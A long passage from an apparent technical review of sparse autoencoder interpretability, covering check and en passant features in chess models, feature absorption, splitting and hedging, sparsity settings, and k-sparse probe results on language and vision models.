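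One can also start from a feature and search for the rule that describes it. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this for a model that plays Othello on a 6-by-6 board. He used a hand-written list of facts about the game to fit a decision tree to each feature, as Singh and colleagues had done for neurons, and measured how well the tree predicted when the feature was on. The tree's F1 was above 0.99 for 35.8 per cent of SAE features in the first layer and 6.8 per cent in the last. The method failed for between 13 and 20 per cent of features because the list lacked the facts needed to describe them. For the en passant feature, the list would have to include both the separate pawn facts and the fourteen pairs, so that the tree could show which of them the feature follows.

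### Thirty features for check

For check, Kutasov and Steinberg tested the simpler cue directly in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* (2024), using one of the chess SAEs that Karvonen's team had released. They did the work in five days as the final project of a training course in AI safety research, and they warn that their code may contain bugs.

Their SAE had 4,096 features, about 3,900 of which were ever active. They focused on 30 that the original team had classified as perfect detectors of check. "Perfect" here refers to precision. Kutasov and Steinberg explain in reply to a comment that many of these features are active only when a player is in check, but that many checks do not activate a given feature.

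Some of the 30 features respond to specific kinds of check. Feature 3911 responds to checks by a knight, feature 3168 to checks by a rook or queen from the side, and feature 2794 mainly to checks by a bishop or queen from the top left. Feature 614 responds to a rook or queen attacking from above, and feature 2381 responds to nearly the same thing. Other features had no description that simple, and almost all of those that did had a few exceptions.

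The coverage score of 1.00 does not show this, because coverage measures only the best-matching feature. That score requires at least one feature, in at least one SAE, that is on for practically every check. The SAE that Kutasov and Steinberg examined also has many features for particular kinds of check, which is what feature splitting would produce. A concept can evidently have its own feature in one dictionary and a set of specialised features in the same dictionary or another.

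Features also differ in where in the text they activate. Kutasov and Steinberg sorted the characters of the game record into seven kinds, such as full stops, column letters and the two spaces in each numbered pair of moves. For almost half of the features, nearly all strong activations fell on a single kind. In the en passant example, the feature shown in the printed game is active on the space after White's move, when Black is about to play. The score of 0.90 was measured at full stops, when White is about to play, so it may belong to a different feature. If the model uses separate features for the two players' turns, then en passant has at least two features, and an evaluation restricted to full stops cannot detect this.

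### Does the model use the check features?

A player in check often has to move the king, so if the model uses the check features, switching them on should make it more likely to write "K", the first letter of a king move. Kutasov and Steinberg tested this by *patching*. They ran the activations through the SAE, set all 30 features to 30 per cent of their maximum, put the decoded result back into the model with a correction for the SAE's reconstruction error, and let the model continue.

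In positions without a check, patching raised the logit for "K" from about zero to by far the highest of any character. In positions with a check, the logit was already fairly high and rose further. Patching also raised the logits of many characters that cannot legally come next in the notation. Kutasov and Steinberg say this happened because some of the 30 features also represent other places in the text.

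The features thus influence the model's moves in a direction that makes sense for check. But all 30 were switched on together, so the result doesn't support the idea of a single feature for check. The experiment also didn't compare them with other features of similar strength. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows why such a comparison matters, using a larger chess model with 270 million parameters. Patching along the direction for pins changed the model's evaluation of the position, but patching at the same strength along a placebo direction changed it more. The placebo direction was for the broader concept of a king in line with a rook, bishop or queen, and was almost perpendicular to the pin direction. The model's recommended move rarely changed. A large effect from patching is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the specific concept it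 is labeled with.

### Removing the plus sign

The plus sign that marks check in a game record is redundant, because the position and the move already determine whether there is check. Kutasov and Steinberg first cut off game records just before a plus sign and confirmed that the model predicted the sign about 97 per cent of the time, so by that point it has evidently computed that the move gives check.

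They then deleted the + sign and let the record continue to the next full stop, so that "Nd4+ 26." became "Nd4 26.". The position was the same, so White was still in check, but the 30 features were almost never active.

This result weakens the most natural reading of the perfect score. In ordinary games the plus sign and the check always occur together, so no score computed on those games can distinguish a feature that detects check from one that detects the plus sign. A precise feature that worked out check from the board alone would have qualified for the group of 30 and stayed active when the sign was deleted, but apparently none of them behaves like that. The random network could not have revealed the problem, because its SAE features score only 0.13 for check even though the plus sign is in its input. The score is probably low because a network needs training to carry a symbol forward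 from several characters back. That control can therefore catch cues such as the move number, but not cues that a model has to learn to detect.

The features do more than detect the plus sign. The text "Nd4+" is enough to identify a check by a knight, but telling whether a rook attacks from above or from the side requires knowing where the king is. The direction-specific features must therefore combine the sign with information about the board. Features that use the board could still switch off when the sign is removed. In the training games, a move without a plus sign never gave check, so the missing sign is strong evidence that the king is safe. Removing the sign from a checking move gives the model contradictory evidence, and the features followed the notation. Kutasov and Steinberg do not report the reverse experiment, adding a plus sign after a move that does not give check, which would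 show whether the sign is sufficient as well as necessary.

With the plus sign deleted, the probability of a legal move fell from about 100 per cent to about 60 per cent. Kutasov and Steinberg argue that a model with no information about the check would do worse, because most moves do not get the king out of check, though they give no figure for this comparison. Some of the information about the check must therefore survive outside the 30 features. It may be spread over many other features, or lie in what the SAE fails to reconstruct. The model may also use a feature for check at the end of the move itself, where it predicts whether a plus sign comes next. Nobody seems to have searched for features there.

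### The same test in language models

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran the opposite experiment on language models, adding the cue where the concept was absent. Other researchers had identified "reasoning features" by comparing activations on worked-out reasoning and other text. But reasoning also contains characteristic words such as "wait" and "therefore", so this method would also identify a feature for those words as a reasoning feature.

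Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text, in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the words that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into text without reasoning. Depending on the combination, this activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the features. For the rest, they had a language model write texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature they examined passed all the tests. They tested only top-ranked features, so a feature for reasoning could exist further down the list.

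Ma and colleagues also offer a simplified model of why an SAE would represent the cue rather than the abstract rule. In this model, the activations for a concept combine a fixed direction for the cue with a part that varies from case to case and is spread over many directions. The L1 penalty sets every coefficient below a certain size to zero. The cue's coefficient is large enough to remain, but the variable part is split among many small coefficients, most of which become zero. The expected amount of the variable part that remains shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. For example, if both parts have strength 1, the penalty weight is 0.5 and the variable part covers 100 directions, the SAE keeps 56 per cent of the cue's squared strength and at most 1.4 per cent of the other part's. They present the model as motivation for their tests, since it leaves out how SAEs learn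 their directions.

Check fits the description fairly well, because the plus sign that marks it is always the same, while a great many arrangements of pieces give check. But the chess SAE also has features for particular attackers and directions, which shows that it kept some of this variation, so the effect is weaker there than in the model.

A chess model that takes the board as input, instead of a game record, avoids the plus sign. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied such a model, Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players at a chosen skill level. They selected positions in which the model blunders at low skill settings and finds the best move at high ones, then strengthened SAE features associated with the relevant chess concepts. At the lowest setting, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent for a random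 control. Features matched to concepts therefore influence Maia-2's decisions even though its input contains no notation, and the control makes this evidence stronger than the patching result for check. The figures are averages over many concepts, so they do not show whether check has a single feature in Maia-2.

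## Why does training give a concept one feature, several or none?

At least one chess SAE had a nearly perfect feature for check, while the SAE that Kutasov and Steinberg examined had thirty precise features, many of which detected only some checks. The training objective is only to minimize the sum of the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, so a concept tends to get its own feature if doing so makes the sum lower than the alternatives would. In small cases, we can calculate the sum by hand.

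### Two concepts that occur together

Suppose that two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that both are present at strength 1. The activation vector is the sum of the two directions, so its length is √2, or about 1.41. An SAE with a separate feature for each concept needs two activations of 1, and the L1 penalty is 2. An SAE with one merged feature, pointing halfway between the two directions, needs a single activation of 1.41. Both rebuild the vector exactly, but the merged feature lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active features from 2 to 1. This is feature composition. (The comparison assumes that every feature's direction has length 1. Training usually enforces this, because an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making its directions longer and its activations smaller.)

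If the dictionary has room for three features, it can keep one each for concepts A and B and add a merged one, which lowers the penalty every time A and B occur together. If it has room for only two, the merged feature has to replace one of the others, such as the feature for B. When B occurs without A, the merged feature can remove only half of the squared error. With a penalty weight of 0.1, merging lowers the total loss only if A and B occur together at least eight times as often as B occurs alone. We should therefore expect merged features for frequent combinations, and more of them in larger dictionaries. Chess feature 172, for a white knight on f3 and a black bishop on g4, looks like one. Such a feature doesn't show that the model treats the pair as a unit, since merging lowers the penalty even if the model stores the two facts separately.

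*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a tiny network with hand-chosen concepts. There were two sets of two concepts, like two colours and two shapes, and every example contained one concept from each set, which gives four concepts and four possible pairs. The network stored the four concepts in two dimensions, with the two members of each set pointing in opposite directions. Four features are enough to represent either the concepts or the pairs, so the dictionary size does not favour either. The SAEs mostly learned the pairs. In the main example, only one of five SAEs found even one of the original concepts. When the strengths of the two concepts in an example varied independently, almost all of the SAEs learned the pairs, whatever the learning rate and penalty weight.

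A reader commenting on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* objected that the SAE's training data don't show which directions the experimenters chose, so pairs describe the data equally well. Anders accepted that the result could be seen as a success, but said that researchers want SAEs to recover the underlying concepts. The objection is strong when every example contains a pair, but weaker for a second experiment, in which 75 per cent of the examples contained only one concept. More SAEs then found the original concepts, but many still learned pairs. The penalty can't explain those pairs, because if all strengths are 1, it averages 1.25 for separate features and 1.41 for pair features. Training may have settled on a solution that was not the best available.

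Two sets of two concepts each are also an unusually favourable case for learning pairs. With *n* concepts in each set, there are 2*n* concepts but *n*² pairs, so each pair becomes rare as *n* grows. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to learn the original concepts instead when *n* is large, though they did not test this. Chess resembles the case of large *n*. Its 768 combinations of piece and square form almost 300,000 pairs, and a dictionary of 8,192 features has room for only a small share of them.

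### A general concept and a specific one

A merger is even more favourable when one concept implies the other, because the specific concept then never occurs alone. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the word "short", which starts with "S". If the model represents "starts with S" by a direction **g** and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction **s**, the activation vector contains **g** on "sand" and **g** + **s** on "short". An SAE with one feature for each concept then has one active feature on "sand" and two on "short".

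Training can lower the penalty from there in small steps:

1. The direction of the "short" feature changes from **s** to **s** + δ**g**, where δ is a small number. Whenever the feature is active, it now supplies a little of the "starts with S" direction as well.
2. The "starts with S" feature has to supply only the remaining 1 − δ on "short". Its encoder weights change from **g** to **g** − δ**s**, which lowers its activation on "short" and leaves it unchanged on "sand".
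3. The reconstruction on "short" is (1 − δ)**g** + (**s** + δ**g**), which is still exactly **g** + **s**.
4. The two activations on "short" now add up to 2 − δ instead of 2. A larger δ lowers the penalty further, and the reconstruction stays exact until δ reaches 1.

At δ = 1 the "starts with S" feature is off on "short". This is feature absorption. If *p*₁₁ is the probability that both concepts are present and *p*₁₀ the probability that only the general one is, the expected L1 penalty is

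$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

In this proof, Chanin and colleagues let the "short" feature's direction grow longer, so the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 1. If we fix the length at 1, the penalty still falls at every step, but only to 1.41, as in the merger of two concepts. Unlike that merger, absorption needs no extra feature and adds no error, because the "short" feature is never needed without "starts with S".

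Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four concepts, one present in 25 per cent of examples and the other three in 5 per cent each. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. They then made one of the rarer concepts occur only with the common one. The common concept's feature stayed off whenever that rarer concept was present, and the other two concepts' features were unaffected.

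En passant also implies each of its conditions, including the opponent's two-square pawn advance. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a dictionary in which an en passant feature also includes the direction for "two-square advance", and the feature for two-square advances stays off in just those positions. Combining the simpler features with AND would then fail to detect en passant, even though all its conditions hold.

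TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption frees one of the *k* activations they allow on each input for another concept to use. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in BatchTopK, a related design that sets the number of active features as an average over many inputs. *C²R* (2026) proves that, at equal reconstruction quality, both L1 and TopK favour splitting and absorption over a dictionary with one feature for each concept.

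Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general concept varied in the artificial data, its feature had an activation of 1.00 when the concept occurred alone and 0.22 when both concepts were present at full strength. It switched off once the general concept's strength fell to 0.75. A single merged direction can't vary the two strengths separately, and the weak activation corrects for this. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports similar "soft" absorption in trained SAEs, where the general feature tends to be weaker when the specific one is more strongly active. This affects coverage, because a feature at 22 per cent of its maximum counts as on at a threshold of 10 per cent and as off at 30 per cent.

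### How often absorption happens in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, using Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for it. They prompted the model with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a word whose first letter it had to supply. First letters are convenient to test because a program can label every word, and because each word implies its first letter. The team trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations at the word, then found the SAE feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to each probe. No SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did.

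In one SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 detected "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most S words but not on "short", where feature 1085 was active instead. Feature 1085 responds to variants of "short", and its direction is only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth as much as feature 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 usually does on S words, so it supplied a similar amount of the "S" direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Switching it off had almost no effect if the part of its direction along the probe had already been removed, so the model was using the "S" component rather than other information in the "short" feature.

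To measure how common this is, they used the following procedure:

1. Find the main features for each letter with a k-sparse probe, a classifier restricted to *k* chosen features, adding another feature only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words on which all of these features are off but the linear probe still identifies the letter.
3. Estimate how much each remaining feature contributes to the model's answer on those words.
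4. Count a case of absorption if the most important feature is at least slightly aligned with the probe (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect on the model's score for the letter exceeds the next feature's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Every SAE that the team tested showed some absorption, including SAEs for two other small language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the highest average rates were about 0.35, and that rates were higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. So in the worst SAEs, a more specific feature had replaced the main one in roughly a third of the cases that the probe could detect.

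The rate is probably an underestimate, since it excludes partial absorption and cases in which several features absorb the letter together. It also covers only the model's first 18 layers, because by later layers the letter information has moved away from the word. But first letters are an extreme case. Many of a model's tens of thousands of tokens are common enough to get their own features, which could each absorb a letter, while few abstract concepts divide into so many fixed, frequent cases.

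### Splitting

Splitting, the OR case, replaces a general feature with several specific ones, whereas absorption leaves the general feature in place but with exceptions. Chanin and colleagues found a harmless example of splitting, in which one SAE had separate features for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and a capital "L". Using both features instead of one raised F1 by about 0.08. Zhang and colleagues describe splitting as a set of specific features that together cover the general concept and hardly overlap. Overlap would activate several features on the same input, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

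Training can leave a general concept without its own feature by merging it into the features for its variants. Suppose a concept has ten variants, exactly one of which is present whenever the concept is. Representing the concept and its variants separately takes eleven features, with two active at a time. Ten merged features, each combining the general direction with one variant, need only one active at a time and make a separate general feature redundant. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with features for "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question" but none for punctuation marks in general. It also describes a milder case, in which a feature for "Lily" leaves the general feature covering every female name except Lily.

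A single general feature can still be cheaper if several variants are present at once. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when. Suppose that *k* variants are active, each adding the general direction plus a perpendicular part of size α, and that every active feature costs λ. Specific features reconstruct the vector exactly at a cost of λ*k*. One general feature costs λ for being active, plus an error of α²*k* for the missing details. The general feature is cheaper when

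$$\alpha^2 \le \lambda\,\frac{k-1}{k}$$

When only one variant is active, the right side is zero, so training never favors the general feature if the variants differ at all. When two are active, training favors it if α² is at most λ/2. A concept is thus more likely to keep one feature if its cases have similar activations and tend to occur together.

This calculation allows a specific feature for every variant. A smaller dictionary has room for fewer of these features, so splitting usually appears as dictionaries grow. But a larger dictionary can also lower the training objective with features that match no concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an artificial distribution on which 1,000 randomly constructed features give a lower total objective than the best two-feature dictionary. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs tended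 to split binary concepts into many features with no clear interpretation. So a low score for the best single feature doesn't always mean that the concept has meaningful subtypes.

### Too few features, or too few active at once

An SAE smaller than the number of concepts has to leave some without a feature of their own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that it can mix parts of these concepts into the features it has. They trained an SAE with a single feature on data with a general concept and a specific one that occurred only together with it. The feature pointed mostly towards the general concept, with about a quarter as much of the specific one mixed in, although the best dictionary for an observer would have represented the general concept alone. The mixing lowers the reconstruction error because the feature reconstructs part of the specific concept whenever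 it occurs. Increasing the L1 penalty didn't prevent the mixing. When the two concepts were negatively correlated, the feature contained a negative amount of the second concept.

This mixing, called *hedging*, gets worse in smaller dictionaries, while absorption gets worse in larger ones, so no dictionary size avoids both. The team measured hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, continuing the training, and checking how far the old features' directions had moved along those of the new ones. Hedging fell steeply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 features but never reached zero.

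The number of features that may be active at once also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the average number, called L0, has a correct value, although researchers often treat it as a free choice between simplicity and accuracy. They built artificial data with 50 correlated concepts, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the concepts. One with an L0 of 18 recovered many of them but mixed others, and in one with an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture. A correct dictionary that was also limited to 5 active features had a squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the dictionary of mixtures. Training therefore favours the wrong features when L0 is too low, even if it starts from the right ones.

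The correct L0 is harder to find for real language models. *Sparse but Wrong* tested SAEs with 32,768 features on more than 100 classification tasks, using probes limited to a few features. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, while many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. Yet in the first-letter experiments, the best single features came from SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different SAE designs and scores. The best L0 also varied from letter to letter, and *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that one setting can be too low for some features and too high for others. Across the first-letter SAEs, features generally missed fewer cases but gave more false alarms as L0 increased.

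An SAE might fail to give a concept its own feature because the model doesn't represent that concept linearly. Artificial data can help test this, because every concept in it can be made linear. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated vectors of 768 numbers from 16,384 linear concepts, two thirds of them arranged in hierarchies, with correlations and very unequal frequencies. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features. The best design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes on the 4,096 most common concepts. Non-linear concepts can't explain this gap. The SAE figure also overstates how well the features cover the concepts, because it averages over features, each scored on the concept it matches best. There were four times as many concepts as features, so at least three quarters of the concepts had no feature of their own. These concepts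 don't lower the average F1, but they would lower coverage, which averages over concepts.

An SAE can fail to learn the right features even when its size and sparsity are correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 artificial concepts in 100 dimensions, with 20 present at a time. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 features and an L0 of 20. Three common designs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the experiment's settings. This is a hard test, because having so many concepts present in so few dimensions causes much stronger interference than in *SynthSAEBench*. But it does show that good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has learned the right features.

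### Rare and common concepts

Whether a concept gets a feature depends partly on how often it occurs and how strongly. Suppose a concept is present in a share *p* of inputs at strength *s*, and its direction is perpendicular to the others. Giving it a feature lowers the objective by *p*(*s* − λ/2)² on average, where λ is the weight of the L1 penalty. With λ = 0.1, a feature for a concept present at strength 1 in one position in a thousand lowers the objective by about 0.0009. A feature for a fainter concept, present at strength 0.25 in one position in ten, lowers it by 0.004, so the fainter concept is more likely to get a feature in a small dictionary. A proportional increase in strength has a larger effect than the same increase in frequency, because the strength term is squared. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs sometimes learned only the stronger of two task-relevant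 concepts, even when it was only slightly stronger.

Evidence from real models also suggests that ordinary SAEs represent rare concepts poorly. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes SAEs specialised for particular subjects to address this. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, the features matched to the rare bird attribute "purple underparts" retrieved four images, none of which showed the attribute. Such a match may fail because the SAE has no feature for the concept, or because the labelled data contain too few examples to identify the right feature.

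If a rare concept does get a feature, though, the same calculation implies that the feature is somewhat less likely to split. En passant has fourteen variants, because in each of the seven pairs of adjacent files either file can hold the capturing pawn. Replacing one general feature with fourteen specific ones would take thirteen more places in the dictionary, and each specific feature would be useful in only a small fraction of the already rare positions where en passant is possible. Splitting becomes worthwhile at a much smaller dictionary size for a common concept with common variants. We should therefore expect rare abstract concepts to go from no feature to one as the dictionary grows, and to split only in very large dictionaries. Common concepts should get a feature early, and that feature should then develop exceptions and split.

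The chess results partly fit this. En passant is rare and has a single feature with an F1 of 0.90, while check, which has many common forms, has features for particular attackers and directions. "The player could give check" does not fit. If it had split into precise features for different kinds of checking move, it should have a high reconstruction score, but its score is 0.27, against 0.93 for the linear probe. Its cases may be spread over features that are each too imprecise to be labeled. A direct test would train chess SAEs of increasing size and follow the en passant feature from one to the next. The published scores don't provide this test, because each is the best result from any SAE in the collection.

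## How much is gained by reading several features together?

If training has divided a concept among several features, a detector that reads them together should do better than one that reads only the best feature. The chess scores don't show whether this is true for "the player could give check", because the chess team combined only very precise features, and only by OR. Researchers have tried other combinations in language and vision models and measured how the score changes as a detector reads more features.

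### How a k-sparse probe works

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may read only *k* features of an SAE. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made it one of eight tests for comparing SAEs. It works as follows:

1. Run the model and the SAE on labelled texts, some with the concept and some without, and average each feature's activation over the words of each text.
2. For each feature, compare its mean activation on the two groups of texts, and keep the *k* features with the largest difference.
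3. Train a logistic regression on those *k* activations. This gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.
4. Measure how well the result classifies texts that played no part in the earlier steps.

If *T*₁ is the set of training texts with the concept and *T*₀ the set without it, step 2 ranks the features by

$$\Delta_i = \left|\,\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in T_1} f_i(\mathbf{x}) \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in T_0} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\right|$$

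The finished probe can express an OR, an AND of fixed facts, or a sum of weak pieces of evidence. It can also count a feature as evidence against the concept by giving it a negative weight. This makes it much more flexible than the chess reconstruction rule.

The selection step is cruder. It depends on the size of the activations, so a feature that averages 12 with the concept and 10 without it ranks above one that averages 1 and 0, even if the second is a perfect detector. It also ranks each feature separately, so it can select two near-duplicates even though the second adds nothing. *SAEBench* uses this method because it is fast and because an earlier study of neurons found that more complicated methods did about equally well. But a low score at *k* = 1 can still mean the ranking picked the wrong feature.

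### From one feature to five

*SAEBench* ran this test on 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography, the language of a speech or the topic of a news story, or judging whether a product review is positive. Each task had 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, reading *k* of the model's activations without an SAE gave 0.65 accuracy, and every SAE did significantly better.

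The *SAEBench* paper also compared the SAEs with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The SAEs' lead grew substantially as *k* rose from 1 to 5, and the paper suggests that SAEs may be especially good at capturing concepts that need several features. However, different SAEs had similar scores, so the results are more useful for judging SAEs in general than for choosing the best kind.

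Most of these tasks are also a poor test of abstract concepts, because they can be solved largely from individual words. The team trained probes on all the activations of another small model, Pythia-1B, and these were 94 per cent accurate. When the model's weights were random, the probes were still 84 per cent accurate. As with the random chess network, the random model's activations still depend on which words are in the text.

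Another *SAEBench* test removes features instead of reading them. *SAEBench* trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learned to rely partly on gender. It then set the features most associated with gender to zero and measured how much this improved the classifier on a balanced set of people. Removing a concept requires finding all the features that carry it, even when one good feature is enough to read it. For most SAE designs, removing a fixed number of features worked less well as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Splitting and absorption would both have this effect, since they leave part of the concept in features outside the chosen group.

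### From one feature to 512

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested much larger sets of features. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B, using the activations of up to 512 features at the last token of each text. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

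If a concept consisted of three or four features, the score should climb steeply up to that number and then level off. Kantamneni and colleagues saw a sharp jump for some tasks, but on most the score rose smoothly as *k* increased, with no obvious cutoff. A smooth rise could mean that the model spreads the concept over many features, or that the probe is combining weak cues that only accompany the concept. With enough features, a k-sparse probe becomes an ordinary linear probe on whatever the SAE reconstructs.

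The table compares one feature, 128 features and a linear probe on the raw activations, for tasks where the paper reports all three.

| Task | One feature | 128 features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains the phrase "living room" | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| News story is fake | 0.968 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Question asks about a cause | 0.947 | 0.968 | 0.984 |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
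| Text message is spam | 0.907 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Text was written by an AI | 0.816 | 0.953 | 0.975 |
| Headline dates from the Trump administration | 0.812 | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| Question asks about someone's beliefs | 0.638 | 0.966 | 0.985 |

The gain from reading more features clearly varies by task. One feature is enough for the phrase "living room". For questions about beliefs, the best single feature is slightly better than guessing, while 128 features together come close to the raw activations. Averages across these tasks would mean little, because the single features come from a different SAE than the groups, and Kantamneni and colleagues picked the tasks because their best features were interesting.

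Some of the high single-feature scores come from accidental patterns in the datasets. One feature separates three news topics from other news with an AUC of about 0.99, but it also perfectly separates short texts from long ones in another dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was detecting length. The best feature for identifying AI-written text is mostly active on punctuation. It works because the AI texts in that dataset more often end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A linear probe on the raw activations picked up the same cue, so the problem comes from the dataset and isn't specific to SAEs.

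### Phrases and abstract judgements

The detailed results of Kantamneni and colleagues cover 46 tasks, which include both token-level concepts and abstract ones. Seven of the tasks ask whether a text contains a phrase such as "credit card" or "human rights". On these, the 128-feature probe is never more than 0.003 behind the probe on raw activations. The gap is larger on most of the tasks that depend on what a text means:

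| Task | 128 features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences mean the same | 0.823 | 0.891 |
| One sentence neither follows from another nor contradicts it | 0.807 | 0.856 |
| An everyday action is morally acceptable | 0.794 | 0.833 |
| A statement about the physical world is right | 0.854 | 0.885 |
| A sentence answers a given question | 0.910 | 0.926 |
| A common-sense statement is true | 0.708 | 0.695 |

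For sentences with the same meaning, the probe ranks 10.9 per cent of pairs wrongly with the raw activations and 17.7 per cent with 128 features. The missing information may be in features outside the group or in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The phrase tasks could not have shown a large gap, because almost any probe scores close to 1 on them. Even 128 features, far more than a person would want to read, do not fully recover most of these abstract judgements.

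The 128-feature probe has a clear lead on only one of the 46 tasks, which involves common-sense statements. SAE probes beat probes on raw activations more often, on 19.6 per cent of the tasks, when they use each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text. That share falls to 8.7 per cent when the raw-activation probes also use the whole text.

Kantamneni and colleagues also simulated a researcher who trains several kinds of probe and keeps the one that scores best on a validation set. When SAE probes were added to the options, the simulated researcher chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score on new data fell slightly. Adding them also gave no average benefit with few training examples, very unequal classes or wrong labels.

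Kantamneni and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues that used every SAE feature at once, across the whole text, and reduced each feature to on or off. Its SAE probes beat probes on raw activations in several safety-related tasks, but the raw probes had access to only a single token. When Kantamneni's team reduced 128 features to on or off, the results got worse.

### When more features make a detector worse

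A larger group of features has more ways to fit the peculiarities of its training data, including wrong labels. In an SAE with a million features, one feature is active on ungrammatical text and reaches an AUC of 0.76 on a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Ungrammaticality is a fairly abstract concept for a single feature. Many of the sentences where its activation didn't match the label were ungrammatical, such as "He will can go", which the dataset marks as correct.

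Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote most often, followed by a 128-feature probe and then a probe on raw activations. The two probes had apparently learned to reproduce the labelling errors. But part of this ranking results from how the disputed sentences were selected. A detector that matched the original labels perfectly would never agree with the vote on these sentences, while one that guessed at random would agree half the time. Across all 1,000 sentences, the single feature and the two probes agreed with the vote about equally often.

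Using several features gave mixed results when Kantamneni and colleagues tested detectors on altered texts. For each of three tasks, they took eight features and had a language model rank them by how relevant their descriptions sounded. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for whether a sentence answers a question, but eight features did better than one for whether a historical figure was a politician.

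None of these changes came close to making up for the performance lost on the altered texts. The "living room" feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. It is not active on the French phrase at all, and it responds less to each of the other translations tested than to the English original. The feature therefore largely represents two English words rather than the concept of a living room, which a test on English text alone would not show.

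In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how to detect a more abstract concept, harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot. They wanted a detector that would also work on kinds of requests missing from its training data. Detectors built on SAE features did worse than linear probes, although people would very much like an SAE dictionary to contain this concept.

A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a forum post about the Kantamneni study, points out that these results matter less to someone who uses SAEs to discover concepts that nobody has thought to label. The commenter adds that the results are consistent with SAEs faithfully representing the model's own concepts, which may not be the ones people want to detect. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, objects that most tests may underestimate SAEs because they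 have used clean labels and test data much like the training data. This objection applies less to these two studies, because Kantamneni's team flipped up to half of the training labels and altered the test texts for eight tasks, and the DeepMind team tested on unfamiliar requests.

### Building a group by OR

A probe with 128 weights can show that the information is present, but it doesn't give a person a short list of features to read. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, by Klotz and colleagues, looks for such lists in two vision models. They trained SAEs on image vectors from CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. The concepts were 312 bird attributes, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and 80 kinds of object in everyday photographs.

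Klotz and colleagues count a feature as on whenever its activation is above zero. For one-to-one matching, they pick the feature with the highest F1 for each concept, as coverage does. For group matching, they add features one at a time and join them by OR. They choose each feature by a variant of F1 that can give more weight to precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

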